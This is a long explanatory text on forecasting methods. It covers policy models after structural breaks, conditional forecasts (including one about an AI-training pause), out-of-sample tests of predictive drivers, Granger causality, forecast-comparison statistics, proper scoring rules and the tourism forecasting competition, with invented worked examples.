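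Suppose the old policy model forecasts that money holdings will grow 5% a year, but the true rate is now 20% (the numbers here are invented). The government then raises taxes, and the model correctly estimates that this lowers growth by 4 percentage points.

| Forecast | Growth forecast after the tax rise | Error (actual growth is 16%) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model | 1% | 15 points too low |
| Latest growth rate | 20% | 4 points too high |
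| Average of the two | 10.5% | 5.5 points too low |
| Latest growth rate, minus the policy model's 4 points | 16% | none |

The policy model is badly wrong about the level of growth but right about the change. Adding its estimate of the change to the latest growth rate gives a better forecast than the latest growth rate alone, as long as the estimate has the right sign and is less than twice the true effect, which here means a reduction of less than 8 points. Hendry and Mizon accept that real forecasts will not work out as neatly as this example. The method fails if the break has also changed how people respond to taxes.

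### Models that agree until someone intervenes

When two models both forecast accurately, their accuracy does not show which one to trust about the effects of an action. Vankadara and colleagues describe a series that changes so slowly that each value is close to the previous two. Today's value depends on yesterday's in one model and on the value from two days ago in another. Both models forecast well, and their forecasts are nearly identical.

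Suppose a price was £10.00 two days ago and £10.10 yesterday. The first model forecasts £10.10 for today, and the second forecasts £10.00. If a regulator had instead set yesterday's price at £15, the forecasts would have been £15 and £10, and past forecasting errors would hardly help us choose between them.

This problem gets worse as successive values become more closely related. If the series has a variance of 1 and successive values have a correlation of 0.99, the average squared difference between the two forecasts is 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02. If someone instead sets the two earlier values independently, with the same variance, the average squared difference is 2, a hundred times larger.

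Vankadara and colleagues also simulated thousands of series in which past values were the only causes, with no hidden common causes. Even in these series, models fitted to 100 observations often had errors several times larger when predicting what followed a deliberately set value than in ordinary forecasting. With real data on electricity use, road traffic and other series, they trained pairs of neural networks of the same design and replaced the last observed value with one drawn at random. For one design, WaveNet, the disagreement between the two networks was then roughly ten times as large when the replacement came from another series. For another, the transformer, it hardly changed. Nobody knows what would really have happened after these replacements, so two networks that agree could both be wrong, but if they disagree strongly, at least one must be.

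### A conditional forecast about AI legislation

The same confusion can arise when a forecaster gives the probability of an outcome with and without a decision. For example, in *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the forecasting company FutureSearch asked the language model Claude Opus 5 how likely AI would be to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damages if the United States legislated a pause in training the most advanced AI models before the end of 2026. The answer was about 62%, compared with 8% without the legislation.

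These numbers alone are not a reason to oppose a pause, even though the forecast probability of a disaster is almost eight times as high with one. According to the model's written reasoning, such a law had only a 1.5% chance of passing, and Congress would pass it mainly after a severe shock, which would account for both the damage and the law.

Such figures can arise even if the law has no effect. Imagine 1,000 possible futures, of which 88 contain an AI disaster. Congress passes the law in 9 of those 88, in response to the disaster, and in 6 of the other 912. A disaster therefore occurs in 9 of the 15 futures with the law (60%) and in 79 of the 985 without it (8%). Someone who learns only that the law has passed should think a disaster much more likely, but a legislator deciding how to vote should not, because the vote would not cause a disaster.

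FutureSearch thinks conditional forecasts can guide decisions when one person is deciding, supplies the relevant background, will decide soon and cannot easily reverse the choice. A grant-maker who is about to send money meets these conditions, but Congress does not. The company therefore instructs its forecasting system to imagine advising the decision maker and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. This should discourage the system from reasoning about what led to the decision. However, the company judges the method by the reasoning it produces and reports no test against the known effects of past decisions. It also acknowledges that the method does not solve the legislation example.

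### The insurer and the person who wants to change the risk

How much someone needs to know about causes depends on what they can influence. In *Forecasts are not enough*, Erdil argues that a company selling earthquake insurance would probably prefer a forecast based on how often earthquakes have happened in the past, while anyone who wants to reduce the number of earthquakes should ask a seismologist. The insurer only has to set a price that covers the likely claims.

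In principle, the person who wants to change the risk could ask for a separate forecast for every possible action. Erdil thinks this would take far too many resources, and that a model of how the system works is a more compact guide. One reader objects that the main difficulty is causation, not the number of forecasts, since a few decisions, such as elections, can matter a great deal. Two forecasts were enough to mislead in the legislation example, which supports this objection.

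Erdil sees the same division in financial markets. Trading firms rarely use academic models of the economy, because an individual trader has little influence on prices and mostly needs to predict them. But a large purchase can push up the price the firm pays, and firms study that effect in great detail.

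## How to test whether a driver adds predictive value

A forecaster can test whether a driver helps predict a target by forecasting the target at many past dates, with and without the driver, and comparing the errors. Each forecast uses only what the forecaster could have known on that date. It is hard to keep later information out of the forecasts and to tell a real improvement from luck.

### The procedure

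1. Fix the target, the horizon and the loss before looking at any results. The loss is the cost of an error, such as its square. If running out of umbrellas costs the shop more than having some left over, the loss should penalise low forecasts more heavily.
2. Choose the strongest benchmark available. For umbrella sales, it should at least use the season and recent sales.
3. Choose the test dates, leaving enough earlier data to fit the equations.
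4. At each test date, refit every equation on the data available then. Choose the variables and settings again too, because a choice based on the full data set uses information from the future.
5. At each date, make three forecasts: one without the driver, one with a forecast of the driver made at the time, and one with the driver's actual later value.
6. Compare the average losses, and test whether chance could explain the differences.

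*Forecast-Based Model Selection in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Clark and McCracken, 2002) describes three ways to estimate a forecasting equation. A recursive scheme refits the equation at each test date using all the data up to then. A rolling scheme refits it using only recent data, such as the last 60 months, so it adapts faster after a structural break but estimates the coefficients less precisely. A fixed scheme fits the equation only once.

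With longer horizons, it is easy to use future data by accident. Suppose the shopkeeper wants an equation that predicts sales from rainfall three months earlier. In October, the latest rainfall figure they can pair with known sales is July's. Fitting the equation to August's rainfall as well would require November's sales, which nobody knows yet.

### How to read the three forecasts

The table shows four possible results. The MSEs in the first two rows come from the earlier worked example, and the others are invented.

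| Result | MSE without the driver | MSE with the driver forecast | MSE with the actual driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver helps ex ante and ex post | 25.0 | 19.2 | 9.0 |
| Driver helps only ex post | 25.0 | 32.0 | 9.0 |
| Driver helps in neither case | 25.0 | 25.9 | 25.7 |
| Driver helps only ex ante | 25.0 | 20.0 | 25.5 |

If the driver helps both ex ante and ex post, the forecaster should use it. The forecaster can also use the three MSEs to calculate how much a better driver forecast would help. In the first row, a perfect driver forecast would lower the MSE by 16, and the existing one lowers it by 5.8, or 36% of the possible reduction.

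If the driver helps only ex post, the equation is good but the driver forecast is poor. The forecaster can give the driver forecast less weight, which in this example could cut the MSE to 18.4. They can also shorten the forecast horizon, or wait until they can measure the driver, as Allen advised for the cranberry harvest. The equation may still be useful for scenarios.

A driver that helps in neither case may still be a cause. Its effect may be too small to estimate or may have changed, or the benchmark may already contain the same information. The forecaster should leave the driver out of the forecast but not conclude that changing it would not affect the target.

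A driver rarely improves forecasts ex ante (using its forecast values) but not ex post (using its actual values). This can happen when people respond to forecasts of the driver. If people buy umbrellas whenever rain is forecast, the weather forecast may predict sales better than the actual weather does. The result may also be luck, so it is worth checking on more dates.

An improvement ex post does not prove that the driver affects the target. *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts* (McCracken and McGillicuddy, 2017) gives a simple example in which the central bank's interest rate affects inflation one period later. The unpredictable parts of inflation and the interest rate in the same period have a correlation of ρ, perhaps because the central bank reacts to the same news that moves prices. If the unpredictable part of inflation has a variance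 of 1, knowing the next period's interest rate reduces the MSE of the inflation forecast for that period from 1 to 1 − ρ². If ρ is 0.6, the MSE falls to 0.64, even though the interest rate has no effect on inflation in the same period.

### Common faults

Statistical offices revise many economic figures. Suppose the first estimate of last quarter's growth is 0.5%, and two years later the office changes it to −0.3%. A model tested on the revised figure may appear to predict a fall in umbrella sales that no one could have foreseen from the original figure. A fair test uses the figures as they stood at the time of each forecast, which economists call data vintages. The forecaster also has to decide whether to score forecasts against the first or the revised value of the target. McCracken and McGillicuddy use a single vintage and the drivers' actual later values. This is reasonable for comparing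 two methods, which is their purpose, but it does not show how accurate either method would have been at the time.

A weak benchmark makes almost any driver look good, as when oil-price models were tested only against the previous month's average price. Forecasters can guard against this by choosing several benchmarks in advance, reporting results for all of them, and judging the driver against the best one.

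Trying many drivers and reporting only the best one is misleading, because a useless driver can pass a test by chance. If a researcher tests 20 useless drivers independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Testing out of sample does not prevent this if the researcher uses the same test period for all 20. One remedy is to hold back a final stretch of data and use it once, for the driver that did best. Another is to require a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false success at or below 5%.

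Researchers also judge drivers by how well the model fits past data or by the p-value of a coefficient, though neither measures how much a driver improves forecasts. One of the best-known definitions of causation in economics addresses this problem by defining a cause as a variable that improves forecasts.

### Granger causality

The economist Clive Granger defined causation in terms of added predictive value. Imagine forecasting a target from all the information in the universe, and then again without the past and present values of one variable. If the first forecast is better, that variable causes the target in Granger's sense. Nobody has all that information, so in practice researchers use a short list of variables. With only the target and one driver, the driver Granger-causes the target if

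MSE(using the past of both) < MSE(using only the target's past)

Here each MSE is that of the best linear forecast one period ahead.

The name "Granger causality" is misleading, because a barometer doesn't cause storms but Granger-causes them if its readings improve the forecast. The result also depends on which variables the test includes. If rain usually reaches one town a day before another, umbrella sales in the first town may Granger-cause sales in the second until the researcher adds weather data.

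A real cause can also fail the test. If a heating system keeps a room at exactly 20°C, it is the reason the room stays warm in winter, but past heating does not help to predict the temperature because the temperature never changes.

The textbook test is in-sample. The researcher fits one regression with the driver's past values and one without, and calculates

GC = T × (mean squared residual without driver − mean squared residual with driver) / mean squared residual with driver

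T is the number of observations, and a residual is the error in fitting one of them. If the driver adds no predictive value, GC follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each added coefficient. With 100 observations and one added coefficient, if the driver lowers the mean squared residual by 5%, GC is 100 × 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3, which exceeds the threshold of 3.84 for significance at the 5% level.

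Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, argued that a test of whether a driver adds predictive value should rely mainly on data not used to choose or fit the model. They defined causation by whether one variable helps forecast another, so testing for it means testing forecasts. A good fit shows only that someone could have forecast well if they had known the coefficients at the start. Researchers also try many equations before settling on one, so they can't fairly test that equation on the data that guided their choice.

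### Advertising and consumption

Ashley and colleagues tested whether advertising makes Americans spend more overall. The two rise and fall together, but firms often set their advertising budgets as a share of sales, so causation could run either way. Using quarterly data from 1956 to 1975, they chose and fitted their models on the first 60 quarters and forecast each of the last 20 one quarter ahead.

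Before building the main models, they removed the part of each series that its own past could predict, and looked at how the remainders were related at different delays. The correlation within the same quarter was 0.50, which does not show the direction of causation. The delayed correlations suggested that consumption affected advertising. They then built models of the original series and compared them on the new data:

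| Target and information used | Error variance, 1956–1970 (fitted) | MSE, 1971–1975 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption, from its own past | 268 | 234 |
| Consumption, from its own past and past advertising | 263 | 222 |
| Advertising, from its own past | 454 | 722 |
| Advertising, from its own past and past consumption | 416 | 533 |

The figures are in millionths of squared logarithms. An MSE of 722 corresponds to an RMSE of about 2.7%, and 533 to about 2.3%.

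Adding past advertising to the model reduced the mean squared error (MSE) of the consumption forecasts by 5.1%, which was not statistically significant. With advertising in the model, the errors varied slightly less, but their average was further from zero. Adding past consumption reduced the MSE of the advertising forecasts by 26%, with a significance level a little below 9.2%. Ashley and colleagues called this "hardly overwhelming evidence", but concluded that consumption probably affects advertising and that they had no evidence that advertising affects consumption.

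One of their trial models shows why they distrusted a good fit. It used advertising from three, four and five quarters earlier to predict the part of consumption that past consumption did not explain. Adding advertising lowered the error variance by 13% in the years used for fitting but raised the MSE by 11% in the years that followed.

The study does not rule out an effect of advertising within the same quarter. The test period was also short, at twenty quarters, and Ashley and colleagues would have divided the data more evenly if they had repeated the study. The advertising figures had been seasonally adjusted with a method that uses later quarters as well as earlier ones, so they contained some information from the future. Ashley and colleagues expected this to favour finding an effect, so it probably does not explain why they found none.

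### Diebold and Mariano's test

Ashley and colleagues knew of no direct test for a difference between two MSEs, so they devised an indirect one. In 1995, Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a direct test that works for almost any loss. For each test date, the forecaster calculates

d = loss of the benchmark − loss of the forecast with the driver

A positive d means that the driver helped on that date. The test compares the average of d with its standard error:

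DM = mean of d / (standard deviation of d / √n)

Suppose a forecaster has made 64 one-month-ahead forecasts. The loss differences have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 6, so the standard error is 6/√64 = 0.75 and the test statistic is 1.5/0.75 = 2.0. If the driver made no difference, a value at least this far from zero would occur about 4.6% of the time, so the improvement is just significant at the 5% level.

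Small improvements take a long time to confirm. If the mean difference were 0.75 instead of 1.5, the forecaster would need 256 monthly forecasts, or more than 21 years, to reach a statistic of 2.0. Even if the true improvement is 1.5, a test with 64 forecasts has only about a 52% chance of finding it significant. Searching through many drivers can also produce a large false improvement. With the same 64 forecasts, the best of 20 useless drivers, tested independently, would appear to improve the loss by about 1.4 on average.

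The simple formula assumes that the loss differences at different dates are unrelated. Forecasts made each month for three months ahead overlap, so a single surprise affects several errors in a row. The variance of d then has to include the covariances between neighbouring dates:

long-run variance = variance + 2 × (covariance one month apart + covariance two months apart)

If the correlations are 0.5 one month apart and 0.25 two months apart, the long-run variance is 36 × (1 + 2 × 0.75) = 90 instead of 36. The standard error rises to √(90/64), or about 1.19, and the statistic falls to 1.26, which is no longer significant. The 64 overlapping forecasts contain about as much information as 26 independent ones.

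### When one model contains the other

A model with a driver is often the benchmark plus one extra variable, in which case the two models are called nested. If the driver's true coefficient is zero, the two models would make identical forecasts with unlimited data. With limited data, the estimated coefficient is not exactly zero, which adds noise to the larger model's forecasts and usually gives it the higher MSE. Comparing MSEs directly is therefore a poor test of whether the driver has any effect.

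Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction in 2007. Let e₁ be the benchmark's error and e₂ the error with the driver. For each date, they calculate

f = e₁² − [e₂² − (difference between the two forecasts)²]

The last term removes the noise that the extra coefficient is expected to add. The statistic is the mean of f divided by its standard error. The test is one-sided because an extra variable can only help if its coefficient is not zero. A value above about 1.645 is significant at the 5% level.

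An invented example shows how a driver can pass this test without improving the forecast. A forecaster predicts weekly sales for 400 weeks, refitting both models each week to the previous 28. Omitting the driver adds 2.5 to the MSE, but estimating its coefficient from 28 weeks adds about 3.5. The MSE is 100 without the driver and 101 with it, and the average squared difference between the two forecasts is 6. The mean of f is then

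100 − (101 − 6) = 5

The standard deviation of f is about 49, so its standard error is 49/√400 = 2.45 and the statistic is 2.04. The driver has predictive content by Clark and West's test, but the forecasts that use it are slightly worse.

Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White designed their 2006 test to determine which fitted model forecasts better. Granziera and Sekhposyan (2018), in *Predicting relative forecasting performance*, explain that the test applies to the whole forecasting method, including the length of the data window and the way the forecaster estimates the coefficients. The window stays the same length, so estimation noise counts against the larger model. For average performance, the formula is the same as Diebold and Mariano's. Here the mean loss difference is −1 and its standard error is about 2.45, so the statistic is −0.41. The driver has not shown any improvement, but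 the test does not establish that it makes the forecasts worse.

These results are compatible because Clark and West test whether the driver's true coefficient is zero, while Giacomini and White test whether the fitted model forecasts better. In the example, the driver would be worth including if the models were fitted to more than 39 weeks of data and its effect stayed the same. Engel and Wu's exchange-rate model passed Clark and West's kind of test.

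### Forecast encompassing

The forecaster could also combine the two forecasts. A benchmark encompasses another forecast if the best combination gives that other forecast no weight, which means it contains no useful information that the benchmark lacks. The best weight on the forecast with the driver is

w = mean of e₁(e₁ − e₂) / mean of (e₁ − e₂)²

In the sales example, w is 2.5/6, or about 0.42. Giving 42% of the weight to the forecast with the driver lowers the MSE to about 99.0, compared with 100 without the driver and 101 with its full estimated effect. A driver that fails Giacomini and White's test can therefore still improve a combined forecast.

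Clark and McCracken test whether the benchmark encompasses the larger model by dividing the mean of e₁(e₁ − e₂) by its standard error. Since f equals 2e₁(e₁ − e₂), this gives the same statistic as Clark and West's test. With squared-error loss, Clark and West therefore test whether the larger model's best weight in a combination of the two forecasts is above zero, while a comparison of MSEs tests whether that weight is above one half.

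Clark and McCracken also study versions that divide by the larger model's MSE instead of the standard error:

MSE-F = n × (MSE without driver − MSE with driver) / MSE with driver

ENC-F = n × mean of e₁(e₁ − e₂) / MSE with driver

These versions often detect a useful driver more reliably, but they need special tables of critical values.

### Drivers that help only some of the time

A driver may improve forecasts in recessions and worsen them in normal times. Suppose it lowers the forecast loss by 6 on average in 20 recession months and raises it by 1.5 on average in 80 other months. The average difference over all 100 months is zero, so a test of average performance would not detect either effect. But a forecaster who used the driver only in recessions would lower the average loss over the 100 months by 1.2.

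Giacomini and White's conditional test can detect this. In its regression form, the forecaster regresses the loss difference on a constant and a variable known at the time of the forecast, here whether the economy was in recession. In the example, the coefficient is 6 − (−1.5) = 7.5. If the loss differences have a standard deviation of 6 within each group, its standard error is about 1.5, so the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. The full test checks the constant and the coefficient together. Official recession dates often come out months later, so a usable rule needs a variable the forecaster can observe at the time, such as conditions in financial markets.

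Granziera and Sekhposyan tested this for American inflation and industrial production. They compared a model that used only the target's past values with models that each added one of more than a hundred economic variables. Tests of average performance seldom showed a difference. But the variables helped mostly during recessions, when credit was tight or when uncertainty was high, and a variable that had helped in the past was more likely to help again. Rules that used this information to choose or average forecasts often reduced the errors considerably, especially at long horizons.

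A driver's usefulness may also change for reasons that the forecaster has not thought to include. Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed a test for this in 2010. It applies Diebold and Mariano's calculation to a moving window of forecasts, for example 1 to 30, then 2 to 31. Testing many windows makes a large value more likely to appear by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. For a window covering 30% of the forecasts, the threshold is about 3.0 at the 5% level instead of 1.96.

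Suppose the loss difference averages +4 over the first 50 forecasts and −4 over the next 50, so that its overall average is zero, and its overall standard deviation is 6. The statistic for a window of 30 forecasts is 4/(6/√30), or about 3.7, in the first half and −3.7 in the second. Both are significant, so the driver was useful and then became harmful. The test does not predict whether it will become useful again.

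### The dispute over in-sample tests

Many drivers pass in-sample tests and then fail out of sample. Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian argued in 2002 that this happens mainly because in-sample tests use all the data, not because the in-sample results are spurious, as researchers often conclude. They also disputed that out-of-sample tests are safer against data mining, since a researcher can search for the best out-of-sample result too.

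Testing a driver on only part of the data can make its effect much harder to detect. Suppose omitting the driver raises the MSE by 6% of the noise variance, and a researcher has 100 months of data. A one-sided in-sample test at the 5% level would detect the driver about 79% of the time. Clark and West's test on the last 50 months would detect it only about half the time.

Diebold made a related objection in 2015. He and Mariano had meant their test for comparing forecasts, but many researchers used it to compare models by pretending to forecast the past. Diebold argued that full-sample comparisons are usually better for comparing models, and that splitting the data protects against overfitting less than people think. He accepted that these simulated forecasts can show how well different models would have predicted particular periods.

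Structural breaks are the main argument for out-of-sample tests. Clark and McCracken show that the usual in-sample test tends to detect predictive power that existed in any part of the sample, whereas out-of-sample tests are good at detecting whether it still exists at the end. If the driver in the example had twice the effect in the first 50 months and none afterwards, its average effect would be the same, so the in-sample test would still detect it almost as often, even though the driver would no longer be useful for forecasting.

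In American data, Clark and McCracken used the gap between two interest rates to predict GDP growth, and stock prices to predict industrial production. Both predictors showed predictive value in the full sample and in forecasts for 1971–1985, but not in forecasts for 1986–2000. Clark and McCracken found the same pattern when they simulated data with breaks in the mid-1980s like those they had identified.

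Failing an out-of-sample test is weak evidence that a driver has no effect, as Inoue, Kilian and Diebold argue. But someone choosing a forecast needs to know whether the driver improves it now, with coefficients they can estimate. The out-of-sample comparison matters more for that decision, and a full-sample test is useful mainly for deciding which drivers to try.

### Testing probability forecasts

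A scoring rule is a better measure of how well someone predicts whether an event will happen than the share of correct yes-or-no forecasts. It gives each forecast probability a score based on what happened. The share of correct forecasts can be misleading because, if a civil war starts in 1.5% of country-years, someone who always says "no war" is right 98.5% of the time.

The Brier score is the MSE with outcomes coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

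Brier score = mean of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the lowest expected score, which is the best, by stating the probability they believe. If they believe the chance of a late shipment is 30%, saying 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Saying 50% gives 0.25, and saying 0% gives 0.30. The average absolute error is not proper, because the same forecasters would minimise it by saying 0%.

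Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which seismologists use to compare earthquake models:

log score = mean of −ln(probability given to what happened)

The log score distinguishes more sharply between very small probabilities than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the log score is 4.6, compared with 6.9 after a forecast of 0.1%. The Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens gets an infinitely bad log score, so a single such mistake makes the average infinitely bad too.

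The three-forecast procedure works in the same way, with the base rate as the simplest benchmark and the score as the loss. In the shipping example, the chance of delay was 90% with a dock strike and 10% without one. Knowing whether there would be a strike improved the expected Brier score from 0.148 to 0.090. The score differences have a standard deviation of about 0.21, so Diebold and Mariano's statistic would typically reach 2.0 after about 53 shipments. But only about five of those shipments would involve a strike, so the result would depend heavily on a few cases and the usual threshold would be unreliable.

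Showing that a driver improves forecasts takes far more data when the event is rare. In the invented civil-war example, the risk factor's effect is more than three standard errors from zero in 6,000 country-years, but knowing the factor improves the Brier score by only 0.000025. Even if the forecasts used the true probabilities, it would take about 9,400 independent country-years for the statistic to reach 2.0. The data set is therefore too small to show that the risk factor improves the forecasts, even though its effect is statistically significant.

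### The tourism forecasting competition

One of the largest tests of economic drivers comes from forecasts of tourist numbers. Economists usually explain the number of visitors to a country with the visitors' incomes, the exchange rate, and prices there compared with prices at home and in rival destinations. *The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) compared models that use such variables with models that use only the past values of each series.

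Tourism bodies and academics supplied 1,311 series, of which 366 were monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly. The methods without drivers included exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight, and ARIMA models, which predict a series from its past values and past errors. The methods with drivers included regressions on current and past driver values, models whose coefficients could change over time, and vector autoregressions, which forecast several variables together from the past values of all of them.

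One measure of accuracy was the mean absolute scaled error, which is the average size of the forecast errors divided by the average size of the errors that a no-change forecast makes in the data used for fitting. If the forecasts are wrong by 12,000 visitors on average and the no-change forecast was wrong by 15,000, the score is 0.8. The scaling lets researchers average results for large and small destinations.

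The pure time-series methods forecast more accurately than the models with explanatory variables. For yearly data, even the no-change forecast was hard to beat. The comparison covered many series and methods, so it is better evidence than a study of one destination, but it was limited to tourism and the drivers economists commonly use there. It also doesn't show whether better driver forecasts or different equations would have changed the ranking.

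Other researchers cannot easily find out, because the organisers could release only the tourism series and not the explanatory variables. In the blog post *Tourism competition data* (2016), Peter Ellis calls this unfortunate because it limits further study of the finding. He says the competition paper influenced how New Zealand makes its official tourism forecasts. Ellis used the released quarterly series to compare several methods without drivers. The Theta method, a simple way of extrapolating a series, was the most accurate at horizons of four quarters or more. Repeating the value from the same quarter a year earlier was also hard to beat, so it is a sensible minimum benchmark for any tourism model with drivers.

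Two of the competition's researchers later tried to avoid forecasting the drivers. In *Bagging in Tourism Demand Modeling and Forecasting*, Athanasopoulos, Song and Sun (2017) call the need for such forecasts a major challenge for causal models, so they used only past values of the economic variables to predict arrivals in Australia from six countries. They also used bagging, which chooses and fits a model on many resampled versions of the data and averages the forecasts. The averaged forecast depends less on which drivers happen to pass a selection test in one sample.

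Bagging improved the accuracy of these models in almost all settings before the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Prices, exchange rates and output reliably predicted arrivals up to that quarter, but not afterwards. Using past values of these drivers removed the need to forecast them, but it did not keep the forecasts accurate when the relation between the drivers and tourism changed.
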